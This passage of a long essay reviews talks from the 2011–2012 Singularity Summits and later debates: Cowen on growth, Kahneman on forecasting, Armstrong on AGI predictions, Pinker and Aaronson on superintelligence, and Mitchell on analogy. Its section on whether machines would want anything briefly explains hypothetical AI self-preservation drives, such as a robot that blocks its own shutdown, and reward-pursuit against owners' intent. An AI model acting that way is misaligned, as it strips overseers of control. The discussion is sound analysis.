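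At that rate, income takes nearly 120 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2 percent a year. Citing productivity statistics, Cowen also said that Americans were producing new ideas at about a sixth of the rate of the 1920s and 1930s.

Cowen's opponent was Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT. Cowen said that cars, antibiotics and refrigerators had transformed his grandmother's life, and that little had changed as much since. Brynjolfsson replied by citing his brother's heart transplant and the digital technology that was changing workplaces. According to econlife's *Is the problem stagnation or education?* (2011), he thought the problem was that technology was leaving many people behind, including less skilled workers. This is a serious objection to the income figures, because median income can stay flat while technology advances quickly if most of the gains go to people at the top.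 It doesn't apply to the productivity figures, which count everybody's output.

Another objection was that official statistics overstate inflation and so understate growth. A blogger at Econlib (2011) thought this left room for a "Slight Stagnation" at most. Cowen gave a good answer on the same site that February, when bloggers were asking whether people would rather shop from an old mail-order catalog or a recent one. Nearly everybody prefers the recent one, but that shows only that there has been progress. Cowen said the right test is to compare two equal periods and see whether things improved more from 1957 to 1997 than from 1917 to 1957. Kurzweil's reply to Norvig about better computers fails this test.

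The claim is also narrower than the book's title suggests. According to Roots of Progress' *Clarifications on tech stagnation*, the hypothesis is that growth in advanced countries has slowed from its peak rates of about a century ago, though it has continued. On EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Great Stagnation* (2011), Cowen predicted that growth would pick up once new areas of research began to produce results.

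### The talk, the debate and the donor

Cowen spoke for 45 minutes and then debated the book with Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, for another 30, according to the program in Vice's *The Singularity Summit Is Nigh*. The fullest description of the talk is two sentences long and hostile. Technoverse Blog's *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011* (2011) reports that Cowen said America was heading for stagnation because its society was too "egalitarian" and soft, and that he offered nineteenth-century Germany as a model. The blogger added, "That ended well, of course." Cowen probably admired Germany's position as the world leader in scientific research and technical training in that period. If the blogger heard him correctly, Cowen was blaming American culture as well as a shortage of easy inventions.

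MIRI's archive lists the debate without a recording, and *The Complete 2011 Singularity Summit Video Collection* (Danaylov, 2011) includes Cowen's talk but not the exchange that followed. Vassar's arguments are therefore unknown, but he could have accepted every figure in the book and still expected an intelligence explosion.

Peter Thiel, the Institute's main donor, did accept the slowdown, and he had been talking about it before Cowen's book came out. At the 2009 Summit he told the audience that America's trouble was a "technology crisis," more than an ordinary recession. According to Forbes, he reasoned that every loan is a bet on future growth, so if technology disappoints, growth falls short and the loans go bad. He also asked people to raise their hands for the disasters that worried them. The New Atlantis reports that about 30 percent, to laughter and applause, chose a singularity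 that takes too long to arrive, and that Thiel said this might be the most dangerous outcome. He noted that American real wages had been flat since 1973, the year Cowen would also use.

When a blogger noticed the resemblance in January 2011, Cowen replied in the comments at Econlib that he had credited Thiel in the book and dedicated it to him, and asked, "so am I a Thielian?" In The American Interest's *A Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2012), Thiel called the dedication gracious and the book incredibly powerful. When Cowen announced his Summit appearance on his blog, he recommended Thiel's "seminal views on stagnation." Cowen, the skeptic on the program, largely agreed with Thiel, who helped fund the Summit, that progress had slowed, but they drew different conclusions from it. Thiel saw slow progress as a reason to push harder toward the singularity, and at the 2011 Summit he complained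 about the public's distrust of technology.

### Which claim slow growth threatens

Kurzweil's forecast needs computing power to grow exponentially, and it also needs that growth to transform everything else. Cowen's figures are no evidence against the first part, but they are good evidence against the second. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who notes that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over about fifty years, with the economy growing at 2 percent, the comparison is:

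computing power: 2^26.6 ≈ 100,000,000

output: 1.02^50 ≈ 2.7

Computing power doubled about every two years, much as Kurzweil would have predicted, with little apparent effect on economic growth. Kurzweil can reply, as he did about the Arpanet, that a smooth curve may have little effect for decades and then an enormous one. That could be true, but he would be conceding, as he did in his reply to Norvig, that computers have not yet sped up the whole economy.

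Slow growth is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion. Good's argument applies only once a machine can design machines, which is also why Norvig's chart did not refute it.

One part of Cowen's case does apply to an intelligence explosion. If Americans produce new ideas at a sixth of the old rate, even though far more people now work in research, then ideas have become much harder to find. Machines would face the same problem. Each improvement would lead to fewer further improvements, which would lower Yudkowsky's *k*, possibly below 1. Thorstad later used this kind of evidence against Chalmers, and both arguments face the same reply, that people can copy a program that does research far more easily than they can train researchers. I think this part of Cowen's talk should have worried believers in the intelligence explosion more than the headline numbers on income, which were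 mostly a distraction.

### From stagnation to "AGI, seriously"

Cowen became more optimistic about growth before chatbots took off. In 2021 he joined an online panel on whether the stagnation was over, and Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* reports that the panelists generally agreed it was ending. That May, in TED's *The end of our 50-year stagnation* (2021), he credited breakthroughs in science and medicine with ending it. His optimism was consistent with his prediction ten years earlier that growth would recover.

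On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He dismissed benchmarks and told readers to ask the model lots of questions, then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he conceded that o3 made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it, but said it beat humans "pretty much across the board." One of his examples was the question of why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones. He had discussed it with the person at the center of the Burliuk market, and thought that even experts would struggle to match o3's answer.

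Gary Marcus called the argument "half-assed." Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, complained that Cowen rarely mentions prominent skeptics, and recalled that Cowen had once posted, then deleted, a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up. The incident is relevant because Cowen's test was that he would know AGI when he saw it, and a judge who has been fooled by a fluent invention may be too easily impressed by fluent answers. Cowen's questions also called for short essays, so they were a poor test of whether o3 could complete a long project, which is part of what people do at work.

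There is no known forecast about AGI from Cowen's 2011 appearance that he could have later reversed. He disputed then that technology was transforming the economy, and he repeated a version of this in his o3 announcement, where he wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se" and that people would take a long time to use it properly. In 2024 he had also explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why AI would not produce explosive growth. He therefore held the same view of growth before and after he decided that AGI had arrived, a decision he attributes to using the model.

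### Half a point a year

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, which he called "very much a guess." After fifty years, the economy would be about 28 percent larger than without that addition (1.025^50 ÷ 1.02^50).

One of his reasons is that, although North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, he finds remarkably few years in which growth was far from 2 percent. He admits he can't explain this, and warns anyone else who can't against forecasting something very different. The argument is compatible with his book *The Great Stagnation*, even though it makes the slowdown look minor, because small differences in growth compound. A country that grows at 1.5 percent instead of 2.5 ends up about 30 percent poorer after 38 years than it would have been. As a guide to machines that can do research,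 though, the record has the same limit as Norvig's chart, and it doesn't include Hanson's earlier speedups.

His other, better reason is that inefficient institutions will adopt AI slowly, however good the software is. In an interview for Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, he listed parts of the economy he considers massively inefficient, including government, nonprofits, much of higher education and the worst of health care. He said he would raise his estimate at once if he saw them rushing to adopt AI, which he thought highly unlikely. In a talk posted in June 2026 on New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he still blamed "human bottlenecks" and still expected growth of about 2.5 percent.

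Growth economists have a more formal version of this idea. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth therefore accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

A simple case shows why. Suppose that a product takes 100 hours of human work, that machines do their share instantly, and that every year they take over another two of the original hours. Output per hour of human work then grows like this:

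| Year | Human hours left | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2% |
| 25 | 50 | 4% |
| 40 | 20 | 10% |
| 49 | 2 | 100% |

In this example, growth stays modest for decades and then explodes, even though automation never speeds up. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence against an explosion later. However, the example assumes that the last tasks are as easy to automate as the first, and Jones and Cowen have good reason to expect the hardest tasks to come last. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that AI will make output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Cowen's half a point a year, starting in 2026, would add about 7 percent by 2040, so he is more optimistic than they are.

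Modest growth would not make AI safe. Jones notes that weak links may slow AI's benefits while speeding up its harms, because an attacker has to break only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system. Cowen has been asking people who worry about AI risk to state their fears as forecasts he could invest on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly bullish, and that buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had paid off well. Investors also have no good way to profit from a correct forecast that everyone will die.

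### The figures so far

The latest productivity figures look much more like Cowen's forecast than Kurzweil's. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent, in an estimate made before the official data came out. The long-run average is about 2 percent, and growth was much faster during the internet boom. (That boom is awkward for Cowen, who said in 2011 that the economy had grown most slowly during technological booms.)

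Total factor productivity is a stricter measure because it leaves out growth that comes from using more labor and equipment. Watt the Econ's *Economic Growth and the AI Revolution* reports that it grew by 1.5 percent in 2024 and only 0.8 percent in 2025, when companies were spending heavily on equipment. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody does anything useful with it. Much of AI's contribution to growth has therefore come from construction and equipment, and there is little sign yet of people getting more done.

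Since 2019, total factor productivity has grown about 0.4 points a year faster than it did between 2007 and 2019. That is close to the half point a year Cowen expects from AI, but several of those years came before ChatGPT, and Watt the Econ finds no clear break that AI could explain. Cowen's forecast will be hard to check soon. If growth typically differs from its average by about a point in any one year, it takes about sixteen years of data to tell a half-point improvement from chance.

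## Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, 2012: the most famous guests

Cowen doubted that AI would speed up growth much, partly because growth had stayed close to 2 percent through many earlier inventions. This kind of reasoning is called the outside view, and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did most to make it known, appeared at the last Summit, in October 2012. He was a professor emeritus at Princeton and had won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on judgment, most of it done with Amos Tversky. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had become a bestseller the year before.

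Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language and human nature, spoke the same weekend. He had dismissed the singularity in print four years earlier, but his talk was about the history of violence. Kahneman said a little about the singularity because the moderator asked him.

### Kahneman's few answers

Kahneman opened the second day over Skype from New York. The transcript, *Q&A* (Kahneman, 2012), is mostly about his work on fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. He told the audience that decades of studying bias had hardly improved his decisions.

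Kahneman first spoke about forecasting when the moderator asked whether the public should challenge experts more. He suggested asking whether the subject allows expertise, and whether the expert has had enough feedback to learn from. He then said he had "grave doubts about long-term prediction of any kind," and added that he knew this was an issue for the people in the room.

AGI forecasters do badly on the second question. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but somebody who predicts AGI for 2045 gets only one result and may not live to see it. Even quick feedback can mislead. Kahneman recalled an instructor at an Israeli Air Force flight school who was sure that shouting at cadets worked and praise did harm, because cadets improved after a bad maneuver and got worse after a good one. They would have done so anyway, since an unusually good or bad performance tends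 to be followed by a more ordinary one.

The moderator also asked about the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Kahneman agreed that people are built for short-term prediction. He said that whether long-term prediction is possible depends mainly on the world and much less on our minds.

That answer is less damaging to Kurzweil than "grave doubts" suggests. Computing power has doubled about every two years for half a century, so simply extending the trend would have produced good forecasts. Kahneman's doubt applies much more strongly to the next steps in Kurzweil's forecast, from fast computers to thinking machines and from there to a transformed world, because neither step has a comparable record to extend.

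### Four likely steps

When asked for a checklist of biases to watch for when thinking about the singularity, Kahneman named only one, "believing in scenarios." People judge a story about the future by how coherent it is and whether they can think of another. Past experience suggests such stories are almost always wrong, because something unexpected happens. He found the singularity story especially appealing because it looks inevitable, but said that "inevitable things don't always happen."

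A little arithmetic shows why a convincing story can be a poor bet. Suppose that a singularity requires four things:

1. Computers keep getting faster.
2. Somebody works out how to write the software for a generally intelligent machine.
3. That machine can design a better one.
4. The improvements continue without shrinking to nothing.

Suppose also that each step is 80 percent likely and that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds of the others. Then the chance of all four is:

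0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent

The whole story is more likely to fail than to come true, even though each step is likely. People tend to miss this because each added detail makes a story easier to picture. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky tested professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviets would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

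The 41 percent figure depends on the steps being independent. If each is 80 percent likely but they all succeed or fail together, the chance of the whole story is 80 percent. If no two of them ever fail together, it is 20 percent. Some dependence seems likely for the singularity, because whatever makes it easy to write the first intelligent program might also make that program easy to improve.

The same reasoning can mislead a skeptic. Showing that one story is improbable doesn't show that its outcome is improbable, since the outcome may come about in another way. If there were three independent routes, each with a 41 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 79 percent of the time. Chalmers had described four routes to a machine that could keep improving. Machine learning, which has since produced the most capable systems, was one of them, but not his favorite.

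### The logician who said "never"

The moderator's last question was whether AI might turn out to be the best tool for correcting human biases. Kahneman answered with a story from his student days. Somebody had asked one of his professors, a logician, when a computer would understand language, and the professor replied with great confidence, "Never. And by 'never' I mean at least 20 years."

The audience laughed, and Kahneman said that our ability to predict what is possible or impossible is extremely limited, so he wouldn't go far down that path. He was doubting his hosts' critics as well as his hosts. A scientist who says that machines will never think is also making a long-term prediction without feedback, and so were Hofstadter and Shermer when they put uploading and human-level AI centuries away. The logician was right about the twenty years, since no computer of the early 1970s understood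 language in any serious sense, but he had no grounds for saying "never".

Kahneman became much less cautious about AI in the years before his death in March 2024. At a 2017 conference of economists in Toronto, he said he thought computers would eventually be able to do nearly everything people can do. *Noise*, his 2021 book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, argues that judgments vary far more than they should from one judge or doctor to the next, and that simple rules and algorithms often do better. This is a partial yes to the question he had declined to answer in 2012.

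In an interview with the Guardian that May, he said that technology was developing very fast, possibly exponentially, while people are "linear" and would find it hard to adapt. He thought AI was clearly going to win against human intelligence, and that it wasn't even close. He said that adjusting to this was a problem for his children and grandchildren, not for him.

Kahneman had expressed grave doubts about this kind of prediction, though he was careful to give no date for his own. His prediction probably owed a good deal to his view, held long before the Summit, that human judgment is poor. That view makes a machine that beats human judgment less surprising. He often cited the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had found in the 1950s that simple formulas often predict at least as well as trained clinicians. Kahneman did not endorse an intelligence explosion, and machines could outperform people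 at everything without one.

### Counting the old forecasts

Later that day Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did what Kahneman recommends and looked at how similar forecasts had turned out. His talk, *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012), drew on predictions going back to the 1950s that the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AGI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single median year, which he admitted was somewhat subjective, and published the data so that others could redo it.

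Armstrong began with reasons to expect little from AGI forecasters. Research had found that experts judge well when they get feedback, when a problem can be broken into parts, and when they agree with one another. AGI forecasters get almost no feedback because nobody has built an AGI. They could break the problem into parts, but he found that surprisingly few did.

He also distinguished "grind" from "insight." Grind is work that gets done if enough people keep at it, such as making the next Hollywood blockbuster, and past projects show roughly how long it takes. His example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and he asked whether anyone could guess when that would happen. The most common mistake in his collection was to treat insight as grind. A forecaster would use Moore's law to estimate when computers will match the brain in some respect,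 then write "hence AGI" without addressing how to get a mind out of the hardware.

The 95 forecasts varied widely. Two typical ones easily differed by twenty years, about seven gave dates after 2100, and there was no sign that experts were converging. Roughly a third put AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. According to MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), this was as true of predictions from the 1950s as of those from the 2000s. Armstrong suggested that such a date is attractive because it is close enough to make the work seem worth doing, but far enough away that nobody will soon prove the forecaster wrong.

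Armstrong also tested the suspicion that believers expect the singularity just in time to save themselves, which Zorpette had voiced in 2008. It is sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law. For each forecaster Armstrong calculated:

gap = predicted year of AGI − year the forecaster could expect to die

If the law were true, the gaps would cluster around zero, but they didn't. Individual forecasters, including Kurzweil, may still be guilty of wishful thinking, but the idea failed the only systematic test it had received as a general explanation for the dates people predict for AGI.

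Armstrong's best-known finding, from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the paper behind the talk, was that experts' and non-experts' predictions were indistinguishable. The finding rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, explained in a post (Grace, 2016) that the column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Some people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The study is therefore not evidence about whether AI researchers know more than journalists.

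Another weakness of the data is that published forecasts will tend to be early, because people who expect nothing exciting for a long time seldom write books about it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, part of an online course on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a quick check for this bias, in which surveys of comparable groups gave dates 0 to 23 years later than public statements did.

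The findings that hold up are the wide scatter of the forecasts and the popularity of "about twenty years." Both are good reasons to distrust a precise date, but much weaker reasons to think that AGI is far off. If AGI comes at all, forecasters who always predict it in twenty years will eventually be right. For forecasts made in 2012, the most popular window runs from 2027 to 2037.

When someone in the audience asked whether greater uncertainty meant expecting AGI later, Armstrong correctly answered that it should widen the range in both directions, because a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. The audience laughed when he gave his own 80 percent range as 5 to 100 years. If he divided the remaining 20 percent evenly between earlier and later dates, he was giving AGI a one in ten chance of arriving by 2017. Most computer scientists of the time would have considered that far too optimistic.

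Armstrong's best example of a careful forecast was for whole brain emulation. His colleague Anders Sandberg had divided the job into parts, assigned a range of possible values to each, and run many random combinations. The resulting dates were spread over the entire century. Armstrong thought less careful forecasts should be at least as uncertain. He may have been too optimistic in calling emulation mostly hard work, since Bray had argued two years earlier that nobody knew which details of a cell a copy would need.

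Since 2012, grind has also produced much of what he would have counted as insight, as researchers trained neural networks with far more computing power and data.

Armstrong was more impressed by philosophical arguments about what AGI would be like than by predicted dates for its arrival. He singled out Omohundro and Yudkowsky's thesis that highly intelligent machines would tend to behave dangerously. He narrowed this to the claim that many AGI designs could be dangerous in unexpected ways, so programmers should be able to convince moderate skeptics that theirs is safe. He said that anyone who couldn't ought to explain why they were going ahead. His argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five well-known claims in detail, including Omohundro's and the forecasts in a 1999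 book by Kurzweil. It concluded that explicit models generally do better than expert judgment, which favors Kurzweil, since his forecasts at least come from a model that others can check.

### Pinker's talk on violence

In his talk, "A History of Violence," Pinker argued, as he had in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, that nearly every kind of violence has declined over the long run. Five days before the Summit opened, he had spoken on the same subject across town for the Long Now Foundation, which summarized that talk in *The Decline of Violence* (Pinker, 2012). About 15 percent of prehistoric skeletons show signs of violent injury. Societies without a state lost an average of 524 people per 100,000 to war each year, compared with 144 per 100,000 in twentieth-century Germany, which fought and lost two world wars.

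There is no report that Pinker mentioned the singularity at the Summit. Khan, who covered the event for Discover, thought regular readers of his blog would already know Pinker's material. The talk's closest connection to the singularity was that Pinker, like Kurzweil, showed trends over long periods, but he used them differently. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* explains why violence fell and warns that the decline could reverse.

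The press coverage left out that caution. Mic's *Human Immortality* reported that, according to the speakers, humanity's "inevitable future" was one in which everyone lives forever, poverty and violence are relics, and human and machine intelligence fuse. The article attributed this belief, including its inevitability, to the whole program. Pinker rejected it and Kahneman had questioned it from the same stage, but the article reported neither man's views.

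### Pixie dust

Pinker had written in his 2008 comment for IEEE Spectrum that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity." He argued that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible, and he listed things that futurists had promised when he was a child, such as domed cities and commuting by jet pack. He added that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust" that magically solves every problem.

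The first of these points is the scenario bias that Kahneman described four years later. It is correct, but it only removes a bad reason for belief. Pinker's list of jet packs and the like has the same fault as Kurzweil's list of things people said computers would never do, because Pinker chose the failures. A child of the 1950s could also have read stories about men on the moon and pocket telephones, which both came true.

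The pixie dust argument was better, and it is essentially Armstrong's objection to "Moore's law, hence AGI." Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, used to make the same argument in nearly the same words. In a comment that appears in New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he recalled thinking Kurzweil's thesis one of the stupidest he had ever heard. He used to explain that computing cycles weren't "magical pixie dust," and that finding out what to do with them might take centuries or millennia of research. He admitted in the comment that he had "utterly failed" to predict the deep learning revolution.

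Pinker and Aaronson were right, as Horgan had been, that hardware alone is not enough, but the research took years, not millennia. In 2022 Pinker made the smaller admission that his intuitions about what large neural networks could do had been wrong. He didn't think this had any bearing on the singularity.

### The argument with Aaronson

That admission comes from an exchange that Aaronson hosted on his blog in June 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). The exchange grew out of emails about GPT-3 that also involved Hofstadter and Marcus. It contains Pinker's fullest argument against the singularity.

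Pinker first distinguished whether GPT-3 works like the human mind from whether engineers can reach AGI by making such models bigger, two questions that people often confuse. He thought GPT-3 plainly didn't work like the mind, since it needed half a trillion words of training, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while a child learns to talk well in about three years. He recognized that bigger models might still reach AGI, because an airplane can outfly a bird without flapping.

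His answer to the second was that the goal itself makes no sense. He called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" and thought definitions of AGI were either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way," or mystical, treating intelligence as a power to solve any problem. He preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He argued that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected no singularity and no "foom," only "better and better gadgets."

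Tooby had reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary psychology, a field Pinker has done much to popularize. Aaronson replied that he had no good definition of general intelligence either, but didn't need one to give an example of superintelligence. His example was a machine that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Starting from the physics of 1904, Einstein needed about a year to reach special relativity and eleven to reach general relativity, so the machine would need about nine hours for the first and four days for the second. Aaronson then added other great thinkers, with thousands of sped-up copies of each. He thought they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth, whatever anyone chose to call them.

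Pinker had several replies:

- Nobody is building such a machine. Current systems don't think as Einstein did, by picturing physical situations and working through equations.
- Einstein wasn't brilliant at everything. He resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself.
- Speed is of little help in a search that grows exponentially. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of possible theories, a thousandfold speedup lets a scientist handle only about ten more units, since 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000.
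- Science has to wait for experiments, and these take place at the world's pace.

Aaronson had already conceded the first point. He offered Einstein as proof that superintelligence is a coherent idea, and said that whether anyone could build it was a separate question for engineers. The second point is a fair warning against treating brilliance as a single ability, but a machine would only have to be brilliant at designing machines to start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had already restated his argument so that it depended on only one such self-improving ability, and Pinker's attack on the concept does not refute that version.

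Aaronson answered the third reply by saying that Pinker had pulled a "switcheroo," because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for skipping hopeless theories before anyone speeds him up. This seems right, though the exponential search would be a good objection to a machine that was fast but stupid.

The fourth reply is the strongest, and a formula that engineers use for computers shows how much it matters:

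speedup of science = 1 ÷ (share of time spent waiting for experiments + share spent thinking ÷ 1,000)

Thinking a thousand times faster would make the work only about twice as fast for a scientist who spends half the time waiting, and about 91 times as fast for one who spends 1 percent of it waiting. At that speed, Einstein would have finished general relativity within a week, but he would then have had to wait for a total eclipse to check whether the sun bends starlight.

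So Pinker was right that a thousandfold increase in thinking speed wouldn't speed up science a thousandfold. But how much experiments would slow research depends on the subject. Pure mathematics needs no laboratory, and many experiments in AI research run on computers. In particle physics or medicine, waiting for experiments could take most of the time. His argument is therefore stronger against a sudden transformation of the whole world than against machines rapidly improving their own software.

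Some of Pinker's shorter-term judgments aged badly. In June 2022 he said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. ChatGPT came out that November, and within a year a judge had fined two New York lawyers over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The case supports what Pinker said about reliability, but it also shows that people wanted to use such systems for real work. He had also asked who cares whether the best driving program would make a good babysitter. Buyers did care a lot about generality, and the same language model now translates, writes software and drafts contracts. There may be no formal theory of general intelligence, but a system with this range is hard to describe as a gadget for one goal.

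Aaronson also made a kind of forecast. He expected to know much more by 2030, for instance about whether these models could produce original mathematical proofs, which they now can. He had been unsure enough to commit to only one year of AI safety work, at OpenAI. The two men debated again on Aaronson's blog that July.

### Would an intelligent machine want anything?

Pinker never doubted that machines could think. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he praised Thomas Hobbes's idea that reasoning is a form of calculation, and held that physical processes explain what the brain can do. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he called AI an "existence proof" of one of the great ideas in history. He objected instead to the belief that a thinking machine would endanger humanity.

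Pinker's main argument is that intelligence and motivation are different things. Humans want power because natural selection made them competitive. An engineer who builds a problem-solving machine has no reason to give it that desire, and people who expect it to have one are projecting male human ambition onto a tool.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker extended this argument to accidents, such as a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns the world into them. He thought such stories refute themselves, because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't understand what its owners meant.

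The people who worry most about AI begin from the same premise. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and he infers that a machine has no built-in reason to care about people. In 2007 Omohundro described drives toward self-preservation and acquiring resources, which would follow from almost any goal, even in a machine with no desire to dominate. Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author, gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It can't do that once it is turned off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off.

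This also answers the charge of stupidity. A machine may understand what its owners meant and still pursue what its training rewarded, just as people understand that evolution "meant" sex for reproduction and use contraception anyway. Pinker's other point, that people would test a system before trusting it with much, is a better reason for calm, though how much it reassures us depends on whether tests reveal what a machine will do once it has more power than it had in the test.

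Russell and Pinker debated all this in a 2020 podcast for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The longest part, more than forty minutes, was about whether superintelligent AI threatens human existence.

Pinker thought AI posed some risks. In his exchange with Aaronson, he listed mass unemployment, the use of data to sort people unfairly, and systems built to deceive. He expected each to need its own remedy, as falls, fires and drownings do, and he rejected a general theory of safety for a general intelligence.

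Pinker held to this view after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023 he discussed the subject by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who had argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania called Pinker and Robin Hanson two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive. When Pinker met the physicist David Deutsch for a public conversation, their host said to Pinker that he had called AGI an incoherent concept (Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*).

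Deutsch was an awkward ally for that claim. He is as impatient with predictions of doom as Pinker is, but he has long argued in his books that AGI is possible and that people already have general intelligence. On his account, a mind that can create new explanations isn't limited to a fixed set of subjects. Humans evolved to find food and mates on the savanna, yet some of them worked out what stars are made of. That would be very hard to explain if intelligence came only in separate kinds, one for each goal and environment.

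## Melanie Mitchell, 2012: the barrier of meaning

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Portland State University, spoke at the last Summit on the same day as Kahneman. Like Deutsch, she thinks people can carry what they know from one subject to another, and she has spent her career trying to find out how. She got the question from Hofstadter. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she joined his new laboratory at the University of Michigan as a graduate student and worked with him for six years on Copycat, a program that makes analogies. According to her *Curriculum Vita*, she has been a professor at the Santa Fe Institute since 2020.

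### What she told the Summit

Her title, "AI and the Barrier of Meaning," comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning." Mitchell (2020) explains in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* that people understand the situations they encounter, whereas even the most advanced AI systems lacked a humanlike understanding of the concepts people were trying to teach them.

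Mitchell argued in the talk that analogy is the key to human intelligence. *Finding the gorilla* (Grossman, 2012) reports two of her examples: John von Neumann's comparison of the brain to a computer, and Darwin's comparison of evolution to economic competition. She said that much of our humor also depends on analogy, and showed a clip of Watson playing *Jeopardy!* and choosing the category "Chicks dig me." The category's name is a pun, since its clues were about women and archaeology. Watson could answer such clues without detecting the joke.

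Grossman objected that an analogy may be entirely wrong, and pointed to the same difference between human and computer memory that Marcus had described in 2009. The objection is fair, because a thinker still needs some way to check the idea an analogy suggests.

Mitchell redefined the singularity as "the appearance of a machine that crosses the barrier of meaning," according to a blog's December 2012 list of the talks. She proposed to reach that point by teaching computers visual concepts that they could reuse in analogies. On this definition, faster chips alone do not bring the singularity closer. Horgan had said much the same in 2008, but he thought the missing piece was the brain's code. Mitchell was looking for something that programmers could study without knowing how neurons signal to each other.

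At the same Summit, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, told skeptics that people who predict what machines can't do are "going to end up on the wrong side of history." His warning doesn't apply to Mitchell's argument, because she was describing what machines lacked and how they might get it.

### From *abc* to *wyz*

Copycat worked on puzzles made of letters. One of them asks: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to? Most people say *pqrt*. A harder version asks what *xyz* changes to. At least three rules explain the original change perfectly, but they give different answers to the new puzzles:

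| Rule | *pqrs* becomes | *xyz* becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every *c* with *d* | *pqrs* | *xyz* |
| Replace the last letter with *d* | *pqrd* | *xyd* |
| Replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet | *pqrt* | no answer, because nothing follows *z* |

People usually prefer the rule about the next letter because it captures how the letters are related. But *z* has no next letter. Some people go back to the start of the alphabet and answer *xya*. Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled out this answer by giving Copycat an alphabet that doesn't wrap around.

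There is a neater answer. The string *abc* begins with the first letter of the alphabet and runs forward from it. The string *xyz* ends with the last letter, and read from right to left it runs backward. The two strings are mirror images, so each idea in the rule has a counterpart:

*a* ↔ *z*

rightmost ↔ leftmost

next ↔ previous

The rule "replace the rightmost letter with the next one" then becomes "replace the leftmost letter with the previous one," so the *x* turns into *w* and the answer is *wyz*.

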